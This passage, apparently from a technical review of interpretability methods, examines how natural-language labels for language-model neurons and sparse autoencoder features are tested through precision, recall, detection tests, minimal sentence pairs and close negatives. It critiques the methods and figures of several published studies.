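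Unnatural writing could also lower activations. The 20 published sentences are grammatical, but many read like motivational advice, such as claims that education is valuable for growth or that communication skills are essential for teamwork. They cover a small part of the contexts in which people use these words. A sentence can pass a validity check and still be unlike anything that normally activates the neuron.

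The best evidence that a unit can stay inactive on text people would accept as a good example comes from a blinded check by Tian and colleagues. Human raters compared real activating excerpts with 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature. They judged 79 percent of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's real excerpts, compared with 83 percent of other real excerpts for the same feature. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated. On average, between 85 and 94 percent of generated texts did activate the feature, depending on the autoencoder.

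These figures make it doubtful that stilted writing explains most of the audit's errors, though they don't rule it out. Tian and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a later model than GPT-3.5, and showed it real excerpts. They also filtered out features that depend on long contexts, and the raters saw only features that were easy to interpret. For neurons, Tian and colleagues regard testing with labels as a clean measure of how well the label fits. A neuron is part of the model, so a mismatch means the label is wrong, whereas a sparse autoencoder feature is only a learned approximation, so either the label or the feature could be at fault.

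### SASC: a score in standard deviations

The audit's precision doesn't measure how strongly a neuron activates or how it responds to text that doesn't fit the label. A neuron with a slightly positive activation on almost every token would have a precision near 1 for any label. Other tests with generated text compare two groups of sentences instead.

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, developed such a test at about the time that OpenAI published its labels. Their method, SASC (short for "Summarize and Score"), works on anything that turns text into a single number, including a neuron or a model of how one small region of the brain responds to speech. GPT-3 first summarizes the three-word phrases that produce the largest responses, and offers five candidate labels. For each candidate it then writes 20 sentences,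 ten that fit and ten that don't. The score is

score = (mean response to fitting sentences − mean response to the others) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the response over a corpus. SASC keeps the candidate with the highest score.

A score based on mean activation can rank labels differently from precision. Take two invented neurons, each with a σ of 2 and no response to sentences that don't fit its label. The first has an activation of 8 on five of ten fitting sentences and 0 on the other five. Its mean is 4, so its label scores 2σ with a precision of 0.50. The second has an activation of 2 on all ten, so its label scores only 1σ but has a precision of 1.

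Singh and colleagues applied SASC to units in BERT, an older language model, that are similar to sparse autoencoder features. The average score was 1.77σ, and scores fell in the later layers. In a comparison with 31 human-written labels for such units, SASC's labels averaged 1.6σ and the human labels averaged 1.0σ. The comparison is biased toward SASC because it had chosen each of its labels for scoring highest on this measure.

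A test with known answers is more convincing. The team built 54 artificial units, each designed to respond to one topic, and SASC recovered the right label for 88 percent of them. Without the scoring step the figure was 75 percent, so the generated sentences helped to pick out correct labels. But real neurons that distinguish "most people" from "the most talented" are likely to be harder to label than units that respond to a whole topic.

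Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, similarly adapted the audit's set-up for newer models, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2. They split a neuron's weights into parts, wrote a label for each part, and had a language model produce 40 sentences that fit the label and 40 neutral ones. A label passes if the neuron's activations are significantly higher on the sentences that fit it than on the neutral ones, by a t-test at the 5 percent level. Between 46 and 71 percent of their labels passed, depending on the model and layer. A random baseline passed 17 to 25 percent of the time, well above the 5 percent expected by chance. This may be because generated "neutral" sentences are blander than sentences about a topic, and some neurons respond to that difference.

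### FADE: comparison with natural text

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, had already raised a related worry, comparing writing text that avoids a concept to trying not to think of pink elephants. They also criticized generated test sets, including the audit's, for being small and often rigid in form, which suits labels about particular words better than labels about abstract ideas.

FADE measures a label in four ways, and the one that uses generated text is called clarity. GPT-4o mini receives 15 requests for text that expresses the label. The prompt asks it to vary style, length and structure, and it doesn't have to state the concept outright. After removing duplicates, Puri and colleagues compare the activations on this text with those on ordinary sentences from a large corpus. Let p be the share of all pairs, one generated text and one corpus sentence, in which the generated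 text has the higher activation. Then

clarity = |2p − 1|

Clarity is 1 for perfect separation and 0 for chance. A clarity of 0.67 means that the generated text produces the higher activation in about 84 percent of the pairs, or the lower activation in about 84 percent, since the absolute value gives full credit to a neuron whose activation falls in response to a concept.

The team tested 1,000 randomly chosen units in each of several sets, all from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2b:

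| Units | Source of labels | Average clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Puri and colleagues | 0.67 |
| Features, autoencoder with 16,000 | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 |
| Features, autoencoder with 65,000 | Puri and colleagues | 0.46 |
| Features, autoencoder with 16,000 | Neuronpedia | 0.43 |
| Features, autoencoder with 65,000 | Neuronpedia | 0.29 |

New labels for the same kind of feature raised clarity from 0.43 to 0.57, so part of the problem is in the labels, not the units. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because the team had used FADE to improve the prompt used to generate its labels. Clarity was lower in the larger autoencoder with both sets of labels. Puri and colleagues suggest that its features represent narrower concepts, so a slightly imprecise label misses them more often.

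One example in FADE is a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" and has the label "belt". Text written from that label is mostly about clothing and leaves the feature inactive. FADE's two measures based on natural text were high for this feature, because the excerpts that activate it do contain the word "belt", and only clarity was low. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which writes labels in a structured language instead of free English, has since adopted the clarity test.

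The 0.67 for Gemma-2 neurons can't be compared directly with the audit's 0.64, because clarity has no threshold at zero. A neuron with an activation of −0.05 on every generated text and −0.10 on every corpus sentence would have a clarity of 1 and a precision of 0. FADE also sampled its neurons at random, while the audit included only labels that had already scored 0.8 or more. A label that is far too narrow can still score high on either measure. Oikarinen and colleagues found only five measures that reliably gave lower scores to labels that were too narrow or too broad. Those five don't include precision, differences in mean activation, or pairwise comparisons like clarity.

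## Measuring recall on held-out text

Sentences written from a label can't show what else activates the neuron. The "days of the week" neuron, for example, also activates on "Google" and "Facebook" when they follow the word "on", and nobody reading the label would think to test those names. To measure recall, a tester has to collect text that activates the neuron and check how much of it the label covers.

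### Searching a corpus for activations

Huang and colleagues searched a large corpus for strings that gave each neuron an activation above zero, and kept the sentence around each string. They then used GPT-3.5 to decide which strings fitted the neuron's label. In the published prompt, GPT-3.5 receives 20 words at once and has to pick the ones related to the definition. The table roughly groups the 20 words for a neuron labeled "color-related words".

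| Group | Words |
|---|---|
| Colors | green, blue, brown, white, silver |
| Places and directions | san, los, hawaii, phoenix, north, south, central |
| Sizes | big, small, long, narrow |
| Others | newly, middle, opened, grandchildren |

GPT-3.5 picked out the five colors and nothing else, so the label covers a quarter of this list.

The prompt gives GPT-3.5 only the words, in lower case and without their sentences. Many of the other words occur in place names, so the neuron may have activated on "silver" in "Silver Spring" or "white" in "White Plains". GPT-3.5 would still have counted both words as matching the label. The prompt also asks whether a word is "related to" the definition, which GPT-3.5 may interpret loosely. The missing context and the loose wording probably both raise recall. But when a label depends on context, such as "numbers in sports scores", GPT-3.5 can only guess from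 the digits, and its errors could raise or lower recall.

### Recall and F1

Mean recall was 0.50, and mean F1 was 0.56. Across the 300 labels, F1 had almost no correlation with the GPT-4 scores that had qualified them for the audit.

For comparison, the team paired each label with a neuron drawn at random from a layer, and the mean F1 was 0.00. The mean can round to zero only if the random neurons hardly ever activate on words that fit the label, so the labels carry information about their own neurons. The result also makes it unlikely that the precision of 0.64 comes from neurons that are slightly positive on almost everything. But this baseline is easy to beat, since a label only has to name one word that its neuron responds to. Huang and colleagues conclude that relying on the labels for practical tasks would be risky, since even the top-scoring ones have an F1 of around 0.6.

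### The mix of test sentences

The audit's formula defines recall over a single set of test strings, Q, which includes both words that fit the label and strings that could expose activations outside it. The recall figure therefore depends on how many of each Q contains. Huang and colleagues don't report the number of corpus strings per neuron or explain how they combine the two groups.

Measured recall depends on how many activating sentences from outside the label the tester includes, even when the neuron and label stay the same. Suppose a tester writes 20 sentences from a neuron's label, and 13 of them activate it. The tester then adds 13 corpus sentences that activate the neuron but don't fit the label. Recall is 13 / (13 + 13) = 0.50. With 26 added sentences, recall would be 13/39 = 0.33, and with five it would be 13/18 = 0.72. Precision is 13/20 = 0.65 in all three cases because none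 of the added sentences fits the label.

The color neuron's recall would also depend on the method. Five of its 20 corpus words are colors, so the corpus alone gives a recall of 5/20 = 0.25. If 13 of 20 generated color sentences also activated it, and the tester combined those 13 with the 15 corpus words that aren't colors, recall would be 13/28 = 0.46.

A tester can avoid this problem by using only activations drawn at random from the neuron's activations in the corpus. Recall then measures the share of the neuron's activations in that corpus that the label covers. The published color list doesn't look like a random draw, because no word appears in it twice. Suppose a neuron activates 900 times on "north" and 100 times on "blue". The label "colors" has a recall of 0.50 on a list of those two words and about 0.10 on a random draw.

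The 0.50 is therefore good evidence that the labels leave out a lot of what activates these neurons, but a poor estimate of how much they would leave out in ordinary text.

### Combining several neurons

Many neurons in a layer have similar labels, so the model might spread one concept over several of them. A color neuron's failure to activate on "magenta" matters less if another color neuron in the same layer responds to it. To test this, Huang and colleagues used a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations of N neurons, adds a constant, and counts the group as active if the total is above zero. They learned the weights and the constant from extra sentences, then measured F1 on the test set.

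One group of neurons had the labels closest in meaning to the label under test, and the other was chosen at random.

| Neurons | F1, random neurons | F1, neurons chosen by label | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no probe | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1, with probe | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 2, with probe | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 4, with probe | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 16, with probe | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.04 |

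With 16 neurons chosen by label, F1 rises to 0.73. Sixteen random neurons reach 0.69, so choosing by label adds only 0.04.

Random neurons do so well because the probe learns from examples and can use a neuron in ways that have nothing to do with the neuron's label. If a neuron's activation is usually a little lower on color words than on other words, the probe can give it a negative weight and treat low values as a sign of color. One such neuron is a weak clue, but 16 together can be a fairly good one. The mix of test sentences may also raise the score. If half of them fit the label, a rule that counts every sentence as active has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67 without using the neurons. The paper doesn't give the share of test sentences that fit the label, so it is hard to judge how impressive 0.69 is.

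Huang and colleagues think the margin shrinks because the first few neurons already include most of the relevant ones. This is plausible, but the margin would also shrink if almost any 16 neurons carried enough information for the task. Either way, the 0.73 comes from trained probes and shouldn't be quoted as the accuracy of the labels. The one-neuron rows are more relevant to someone who wants to look up a neuron and trust its description.

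### What the labels leave out

Huang and colleagues inspected 100 labels that had missed some of their neuron's activations. At least six of the neurons activated on opposites of the labeled concept, and some activated on text with a similar grammatical structure, as in "on Facebook". In most cases, the neuron activated on text that was unrelated to the label but formed a coherent concept.

In some of the published examples, a neuron activates in a sentence with no obvious connection to its explanation. The "color-related words" neuron activates in a sentence about a woman who opened a bakery. The neuron for "most" and comparison activates in one about palpable hostility between two people, and the neuron for reflexive pronouns activates in one about twisting a doorknob.

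Coherent groups of missed activations suggest that the neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several distinct concepts. If the missed activations were noise around zero, they should be scattered over unrelated words. A common explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. A label can then describe one concept correctly and still have low recall. If a neuron activates equally often on colors, place names and sizes, the label "colors" can have a precision of 1, but its recall is 0.33.

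Since better wording for a single concept won't solve this, the label has to list several concepts or become so general that it covers many things the neuron ignores. For instance, "adjectives and names" would cover most of the color neuron's list but probably have very low precision.

One weakness of this analysis is that people are good at seeing patterns in word lists. Anyone who sorts 20 words after seeing them will find some groups, so the groups in the color table are weaker evidence than they appear. Huang and colleagues don't report how often they would have found a coherent concept in random strings.

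### The choice of corpus

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), an older study, included that comparison. Two annotators judged whether the ten sentences that most strongly activated a BERT neuron shared a pattern. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 such sets. With ten random sentences, both found one in only 4 of 29 sets, but they disagreed about another 11. Some of the coherent concepts in the audit could therefore be accidental, though probably not most of them.

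Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the pattern in a neuron's most activating sentences changed with the corpus. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event. In novels, they described characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Across four corpora, the team counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

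They traced this partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the ten farthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. Each corpus also occupies its own region, so these top sentences differ between corpora. Arbitrary mixtures of neurons produced patterns just as often as single neurons did (27 of 33 sets). A coherent set of top sentences is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has one clear role.

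The figures don't transfer to GPT-2 XL. BERT dates from 2018, and its "neurons" in this study were the components of a summary of the whole sentence, while GPT-2's neurons respond to each token. But the same problem can affect any recall test. The label "questions about the meaning of songs" might cover nearly everything that strongly activates neuron 221 on Quora and almost nothing on Wikipedia. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing on several datasets. Huang and colleagues used one large corpus that they don't name, so readers can't tell from the paper how similar it was to the text OpenAI's labels were based on.

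More recent work on sparse autoencoders gives mixed evidence on how much the corpus matters. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran 10 million tokens of web text through a version of Gemma 2 with an autoencoder of 131,000 features. On average, 15 percent of the features in a layer never activated, so their recall could not be measured. On text closer to the autoencoder's training data, that share fell to 1 percent. But they also found that using the autoencoder's own training data made little difference to the labels' scores. The corpus may matter more for finding rare activations than for describing common ones.

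### EleutherAI's detection test

In 2024, EleutherAI published a simpler way to test labels on held-out text, called the detection test. A language model receives the label and a few passages, and decides whether the feature activates anywhere in each passage. The tester then compares these answers with the feature's real activations.

The first version used 50 passages that activate the feature and 20 random ones that don't, shown five at a time in mixed order. Paulo and colleagues later used 100 of each. They took ten activating passages from each tenth of the feature's activations, ranked by strength, so that weak activations counted as much as strong ones. EleutherAI's 2024 results use balanced accuracy, which Neuronpedia also gives as the formula for a related test:

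balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

The first fraction is recall, and the second is the share of non-activating passages that the model correctly rejects. If the model recognizes 80 of 100 activating passages and rejects 95 of 100 others, balanced accuracy is 0.875. Adding more non-activating passages of the same kind would barely change the score. Recall measured this way also avoids the problem with the audit's mix of sentences, because it uses only the feature's own activations, sampled evenly across their range.

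EleutherAI illustrates the two ways a label can fail with a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. If half of the activating passages contain "won't stop", the model rejects them, so recall is 0.50 and balanced accuracy falls to about 0.75. The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it scores almost perfectly because all the activating passages contain "stop" and random passages rarely do. EleutherAI acknowledges that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision. Detection is therefore much better at exposing low recall than low precision.

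It is also less strict than the audit about where the activation occurs. If a passage mentions something blue but the neuron activates on "north", the label "colors" still gets credit. Neuronpedia describes a companion test called fuzzing, which marks some tokens and asks the model whether they should activate the feature. A label that scores well on fuzzing and badly on detection may name the right tokens but leave out the context required for them to activate the feature.

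The problem of rare features, which Zhang and Wang illustrate with Socrates and Los Angeles, doesn't affect the version with 100 activating passages for every feature. But they also object that yes-or-no tests don't measure the strength of activations. In their alternative, a model ranks three passages from weakest to strongest activation. They tried it on 80 artificial features, each with a correct label and one that swapped medium and strong activations. The correct label scored higher on the ranking test for all 80 features, but on yes-or-no tests for at most 22. This is expected, because the swap changed only strength. Detection is still suitable for measuring how much a label leaves out.

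Detection results also help explain the audit's low recall. Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from a feature's strongest examples with labels written from its whole range of activations. Labels from the strongest examples were more concise and better at rejecting non-activating passages, but they missed more of the activating ones, and their accuracy fell faster as activations got weaker. OpenAI's explainer was given only a neuron's strongest excerpts, so its labels probably have the same weakness. However, Paulo and colleagues found that using the whole range sometimes led to labels too broad to be useful.

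Recall can also fall when a polysemantic neuron gets a narrow label. If a neuron activates strongly on colors and weakly on place names, its top five excerpts may all be about colors, so the explainer gets no examples of place names. The audit's search would find them, because it counts every activation above zero.

Paulo and colleagues found more direct evidence that the type of unit matters. With the same pipeline, autoencoder features scored significantly higher than neurons. Counting only the most active neurons on each token improved the neurons' scores but didn't close the gap. Sparse autoencoders are designed to separate the concepts that neurons mix together, so we would expect this gap if polysemanticity causes many of the errors.

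### Several labels for one neuron

Giving each neuron several labels should improve recall. On the color neuron's list, "colors" covers 5 of the 20 words. Adding "places and directions" raises the total to 12, and "sizes" raises it to 16, so recall rises from 0.25 to 0.80. This gain is overstated because the extra labels came from reading the same list, so they need to be tested on fresh text. They could also lower precision, since nobody has checked whether the neuron activates on "east" or "enormous".

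*NeuronScope*, from January 2026, automates the approach. GPT-4o writes a broad description from a neuron's strongest excerpts, then splits it into single conditions. A clustering program groups conditions with similar meanings and picks one from each group as a label. GPT-4o then rewrites each label up to five times, using the label's score as feedback. The test covered the 200 neurons that activated most often in each of four layers of three models.

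| Model | Average labels per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Rewriting raised the score by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. The score is again the correlation between real and simulated activations, with a fine-tuned Llama model as the simulator, so these are not gains in recall. They also don't come from using several labels, because both versions of the system had the same number of labels per neuron and differed only in the rewriting. The work compares the system with an outside method that writes one description per neuron, but it gives only example descriptions, without scores. It therefore doesn't test whether several labels cover more of a neuron's activations than one good label.

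The number of labels is also a doubtful measure of how many concepts a neuron responds to. The program groups GPT-4o's descriptions by wording, so two descriptions of the same behavior can fall into different groups. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has three labels: the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution, and towns in general. Rolla is a university town in Missouri, so the first two labels are special cases of the third. The neuron may well respond to only one concept, and searching held-out text for other town names could show how broad that concept is.

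## Testing labels on counterfactual sentence pairs

When a neuron activates on an unexpected corpus sentence, the label is incomplete, but it is rarely clear from the sentence what the label is missing. For example, the "color-related words" neuron activates in a sentence about a woman who opened a bakery. The cause could be a particular word, its grammatical role, or something earlier in the sentence. Missing activations are just as hard to interpret. The neuron for reflexive pronouns activates in "They blamed themselves" but not in "She prepared herself". The two sentences differ in subject, verb and pronoun, so any of these could be the reason.

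Changing one thing at a time narrows down what a neuron might be responding to. "They blamed themselves" and "They prepared themselves" differ only in the verb, so if the neuron activates on the pronoun in both, the verb isn't the reason. Linguists call such sentences a minimal pair. Some properties are hard to isolate this way. Replacing "They" with "She" in "They prepared themselves" also requires changing "themselves" to "herself", because English reflexive pronouns have to agree with the subject.

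### Building and reading a pair

A tester can build a pair in four steps:

1. Choose a sentence that fits the label.
2. Change the word or phrase that makes it fit, so that the label now predicts no activation, and leave the rest alone.
3. Run both sentences through the model and record the activation on the word that changed.
4. Repeat with other sentences and other words, since a single pair may reflect a quirk of one word.

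Each pair has four possible results.

| Original sentence | Edited sentence | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | Both predictions are right |
| active | active | The neuron doesn't need the labeled property (Type II error) |
| inactive | inactive | The neuron ignores something the label covers (Type I error) |
| inactive | active | Both predictions are wrong |

A tester can also make an edit that should not change the label's prediction. For the color neuron, "She painted the sky in shades of violet" could become "She painted the sky in shades of magenta". If the activation disappears, the label is too broad, and the tester knows that the choice of color word is responsible.

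Because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, differences later in the sentence can't affect the measurement, but differences earlier in the sentence can.

### Opposites

The audit's most detailed example is a neuron labeled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues replaced adjectives meaning "minor" with their opposites, and published 18 of the resulting pairs, including these:

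| Fits the label | Opposite |
|---|---|
| a negligible impact on the economy | a drastic impact on the economy |
| a minor turning point | a major turning point |
| a paltry amount of donations | a considerable amount of donations |
| a trivial event in history | a momentous event in history |
| a light discussion | a serious discussion |

Under the label, the neuron should not activate on the opposites, but it activated strongly on them, and its activations had a similar distribution on both sets of adjectives. Smallness is therefore not necessary for the neuron to activate.

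The original and edited sentences can have similar distributions of activations even if every swap changed the activation. For example, if three original sentences have activations of 4, 2 and 0, and their edited versions have 0, 4 and 2, the two sets contain the same values. But the average size of the change within a pair is (4 + 2 + 2) / 3, or about 2.7, whereas it would be near 0 for a neuron that ignored the swap. The strong activations on words like "drastic" are enough to refute the label, but the differences within pairs would show whether the neuron distinguishes large from small at all.

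A better label might be "words for how large or important something is". The 18 pairs fit this label, but the neuron might instead activate on any adjective in these positions. Changing "a negligible impact" to "a regional impact" would help to distinguish these explanations. The original label also mentions changes, issues and improvements, but two of the published sentences are about a tiny dinosaur and small sand dunes. Edits that keep "minor" and change the noun, as in "a minor poet", would test whether the noun affects the neuron's activation.

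At least six of the 100 labels that Huang and colleagues inspected had errors because the neuron also activated on the opposite of what the label described. One neuron, labeled "the word 'below' and phrases related to it", also activated on "above", though whether this is an error depends on how one interprets the label, since "above" is arguably related to "below". Another neuron had a label about continuation, particularly of reading, and also activated on "ended". The true number may be higher than six, because inspecting missed activations reveals an opposite only if the corpus search found one. Testing antonym pairs for all 100 labels would give a better count.

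One plausible reason for these errors is that opposites appear in the same contexts. Many sentences that contain "a minor impact on the economy" would still make sense with "major", so a neuron that responds partly to the surrounding words may respond to both words.

The published pairs aren't all minimal. In ten of the 18, the adjective is the only difference. In two more, the other differences come after the adjective, where they can't affect its activation. Five pairs also switch between "a" and "an" just before the adjective, and one removes "no" earlier in the sentence. Even in the cleanest pairs, the two adjectives can differ in tone, frequency, and number of tokens.

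These extra differences matter less here because the neuron kept activating despite them. If it had stopped, they would be a serious problem, because any of them could have been the cause. The 18 different opposites are unlikely to have each activated the neuron for some unrelated reason. The larger limitation is that the detailed results cover one neuron, so they don't show how many of the 300 labels would fail the same test.

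### The "days of the week" neuron

The label "days of the week" produces both false positives and false negatives for one neuron. The neuron also activates on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". Huang and colleagues found that the day names that don't activate it are ones without "on" before them. This suggests that the neuron responds to names after "on", of which days of the week are a common example.

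Comparing "on Monday" with "on Facebook" tests only whether the day name matters. To test the preposition as well, a tester needs four sentences that combine two prepositions with two names. The table gives the predictions of three possible labels.

| Sentence | "Days of the week" | "Names after 'on'" | "Days of the week after 'on'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She posted on Monday | active | active | active |
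| She posted about Monday | active | inactive | inactive |
| She posted on Facebook | inactive | active | inactive |
| She posted about Facebook | inactive | inactive | inactive |

Only the middle two sentences can distinguish the labels, because all three labels make the same predictions for the first and last. The word "about" works with both names, while "every" would produce the awkward phrase "every Facebook". The audit's observations fit "names after 'on'" best, but they come from sentences that also differ in other ways.

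However, in one of the audit's published examples, a neuron with the same label activates on "Wednesday" in "I have a music class every Wednesday evening", which does not contain "on". This could be a different neuron, since many neurons share a label. If it is the same one, "on" must strengthen the activation without being necessary for it.

The size of the activations can reveal a partial effect like this. Suppose the neuron's activation is 5 on "on Monday", 1 on "about Monday", 3 on "on Facebook" and 0 on "about Facebook". With a threshold of zero, three sentences count as active, which matches none of the labels in the table. Changing "about" to "on" raises the activation by 4 for Monday and 3 for Facebook, an average of 3.5. Changing "Facebook" to "Monday" raises it by 2 after "on" and 1 after "about", an average of 1.5. For this invented neuron, the preposition matters more than the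 day name, though both contribute.

A full test would use all seven days of the week, several platforms, and verbs other than "posted". It would also need phrases such as "on paper", because the neuron might activate on any noun after "on". But someone first has to think of testing "Facebook", and here the idea came from the neuron's unexpected activations.

### Revising labels with counterexamples

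OpenAI had already raised its simulation scores by having GPT-4 invent counterexamples and revise its labels. Bills and colleagues credit Henk Tillman with running the main revision experiments, and Leo Gao and Dan Mossing with investigating "negative finding", which presumably means searching for text that fits a label but doesn't activate the neuron.

A counterexample provides less information than a minimal pair because it doesn't have to resemble a sentence for which the label correctly predicts whether the neuron activates. If the "days of the week" neuron activates on "Search for it on Google", the label is incomplete, but GPT-4 could revise it to "days of the week and technology companies". If the neuron doesn't activate on "Search for it with Google", adding that sentence would direct attention to the preposition.

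The method is limited to the examples the language model generates. As EleutherAI points out, a model writing counterexamples for a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" might use only "don't stop".

Later systems test and revise labels repeatedly. *SAGE* (2025) does this with several candidate labels for each sparse autoencoder feature, partly because one feature may respond to several distinct patterns. The most useful edits are those where the candidate labels lead to different predictions.

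In one case from *SAEExplainer*, Neuronpedia's label for a feature was about third-person singular verbs, but text written from that label failed to activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* produced a much narrower label, the word "Hates" in film titles. A pair of invented titles, "Everyone Hates Sam" and "Everyone Loves Sam", could test the two labels. Both titles contain a third-person singular verb, so Neuronpedia's label predicts activation on both, while the narrower one predicts it only on the first. The sentence "Everyone hates rain" would test whether the feature also activates outside film titles.

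A second feature had a Neuronpedia label about web development instructions, but text written to match that label produced zero activation. The replacement label refers to the programming language Dart and particular objects used in its code. The paper presents both cases as examples of its method's success, so they show that such errors can occur but not how common they are.

### Close negatives and structured labels

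Writing edits for thousands of labels takes a lot of work, and edited sentences can be odd, as in the audit's pair that contains "a nonconservative new approach". A tester can instead search existing text for close negatives, which are passages that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the unit.

Close negatives can greatly change a label's measured precision. For example, the "stop" feature has the label "the word 'stop'". On 100 activating passages and 100 random ones, one of which contains "stop", the label's precision is 100/101, or 0.99. If the random passages are replaced with 100 passages about bus stops and stop signs, precision falls to 100/200, or 0.50, because the label is too broad and covers those passages too.

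EleutherAI finds difficult cases by looking for sparse autoencoder features whose directions have high cosine similarity. A feature's direction is a list of numbers describing what the feature adds when the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. A good label should distinguish the texts that activate its own feature from those that activate a close neighbor. This test is useful for large autoencoders, which often split one broad concept into several similar features.

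Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, use similarity search to find negative sentences. They argue that existing labels tend to be too broad and to overlook polysemanticity, and that close negatives are better at proving such labels wrong. They also report that close negatives expose biases in existing interpretability methods. We would expect tests that use random text to be biased toward broad labels, as the "stop" example shows.

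Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi propose two changes to how labels are written and report that both improved label quality. The first is a structured format that divides a label into components. For the "days of the week" neuron, for instance, one component could be "day names after 'on'" and another "internet platforms after 'on'". A tester could then check each component separately and remove any that failed. The second change is to refine labels through a tree of revisions. A label can lead to several alternatives, each of which can be revised further, so a bad early revision doesn't have to determine the final label.

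Their results are for sparse autoencoder features, so they don't provide a corrected precision for OpenAI's neuron labels. Close negatives also have a narrower use than the audit's antonym pairs. The tester selects them because they leave the unit inactive, so they can show that a label is too broad but not that it omits inputs that activate the unit. For example, a set of close negatives for the "minor changes" neuron would exclude "drastic impact", which activates the neuron. Similar sentences may still differ in several ways, so a false prediction is harder to trace to one property than in a minimal pair.

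Similar examples can also help when someone first writes a label. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses them to label neurons in image models. For each image that strongly activates a neuron, it finds a similar image that activates the neuron only weakly. A vision-language model receives the two sets and describes what appears in the first but not the second. If the first set showed dogs wearing collars and the second showed similar dogs without them, the comparison would suggest "collars", while the first set alone might suggest "dogs".

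### Inserted words and paraphrases

*Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used edits to test a more ambitious label, that a feature represents reasoning. Other researchers had found features that seemed to fit this label because they activated much more on step-by-step solutions than on direct answers. But step-by-step solutions also contain more words such as "wait", "but" and "let", so a feature that detects those words would show the same difference.

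For each combination of model, layer and dataset, the team chose the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text. They found the tokens that most strongly activated each feature, then inserted a few of them into text without reasoning. In the simplest version, they added three tokens at the start, spread them through the text, or used them to replace random words. They measured the effect as

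d = (mean activation with inserted tokens − mean activation without them) / s

where s is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. They called a feature "token-driven" if d was at least 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant at the 1 percent level. Across 22 combinations, between 45 and 90 percent of the features activated after the team inserted a few associated tokens.

The figure may make the word-detector explanation look somewhat better supported than it is. Ma and colleagues classified each feature by its strongest response to any of several insertion methods, so each feature had several chances to respond. They also compared the edited and unedited texts as independent groups, although each edited text was paired with an unedited one. Comparing the texts within each pair would have shown how consistently the insertion worked.

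For features that didn't respond to inserted tokens, a language model wrote more elaborate tests. It wrote ordinary texts in the style of a reasoning trace, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that begins with "Okay", and these activated the features. It also wrote paraphrases that preserved the reasoning but changed its wording, and these suppressed the features. None of the features the team analyzed met all of its criteria for representing reasoning.

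Ma and colleagues suggest that the training method encourages this outcome. Training penalizes sparse autoencoders for using many features at once. In a simplified mathematical model, this penalty preserves a stable cue, such as a recurring word, while the signal from reasoning that varies in wording shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions it is spread across. The model assumes that the cue and the reasoning are neatly separable, so it offers a possible mechanism but doesn't show that real autoencoders behave this way.

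The criteria were also strict. A feature had to remain stable when the style and vocabulary changed, and the language model was searching for failures. A feature could fail this test and still be right on most ordinary text.

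## Why a high simulation score can go with low precision and recall

Among the 300 labels in their audit, Huang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and the simulation score, which measures how well GPT-4 predicted a neuron's activations from its label. There was therefore no reason to expect a label that scored 0.95 to do better on new sentences than one that scored 0.82.

### The narrow range of scores

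The correlation of −0.1 is weaker evidence against the scores than it looks, because all 300 labels scored at least 0.8, and correlations are usually weaker over a narrow range of a variable than over its full range. For example, height matters a great deal for basketball ability in the general population, but it is a poor guide to who plays best among professionals, nearly all of whom are tall.

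Statisticians have a standard formula for the size of this effect. Let r be the correlation over the full range, and let u be the standard deviation of the scores in the slice divided by their standard deviation over the full range. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation within the slice is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Both u and r can be estimated roughly. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports a mean and standard error for the scores of 400 neurons from OpenAI's release, which imply a standard deviation of about 0.2. Scores restricted to between 0.8 and 1 probably have a standard deviation of about 0.05, so u is about 0.25. The closest available figure for r is from sparse autoencoder features, for which EleutherAI found a correlation of 0.61 between simulation scores and the average of its detection and fuzzing scores.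 With these values, the formula gives a correlation of 0.19, so even a fairly strong relationship would look weak among the audit's labels.

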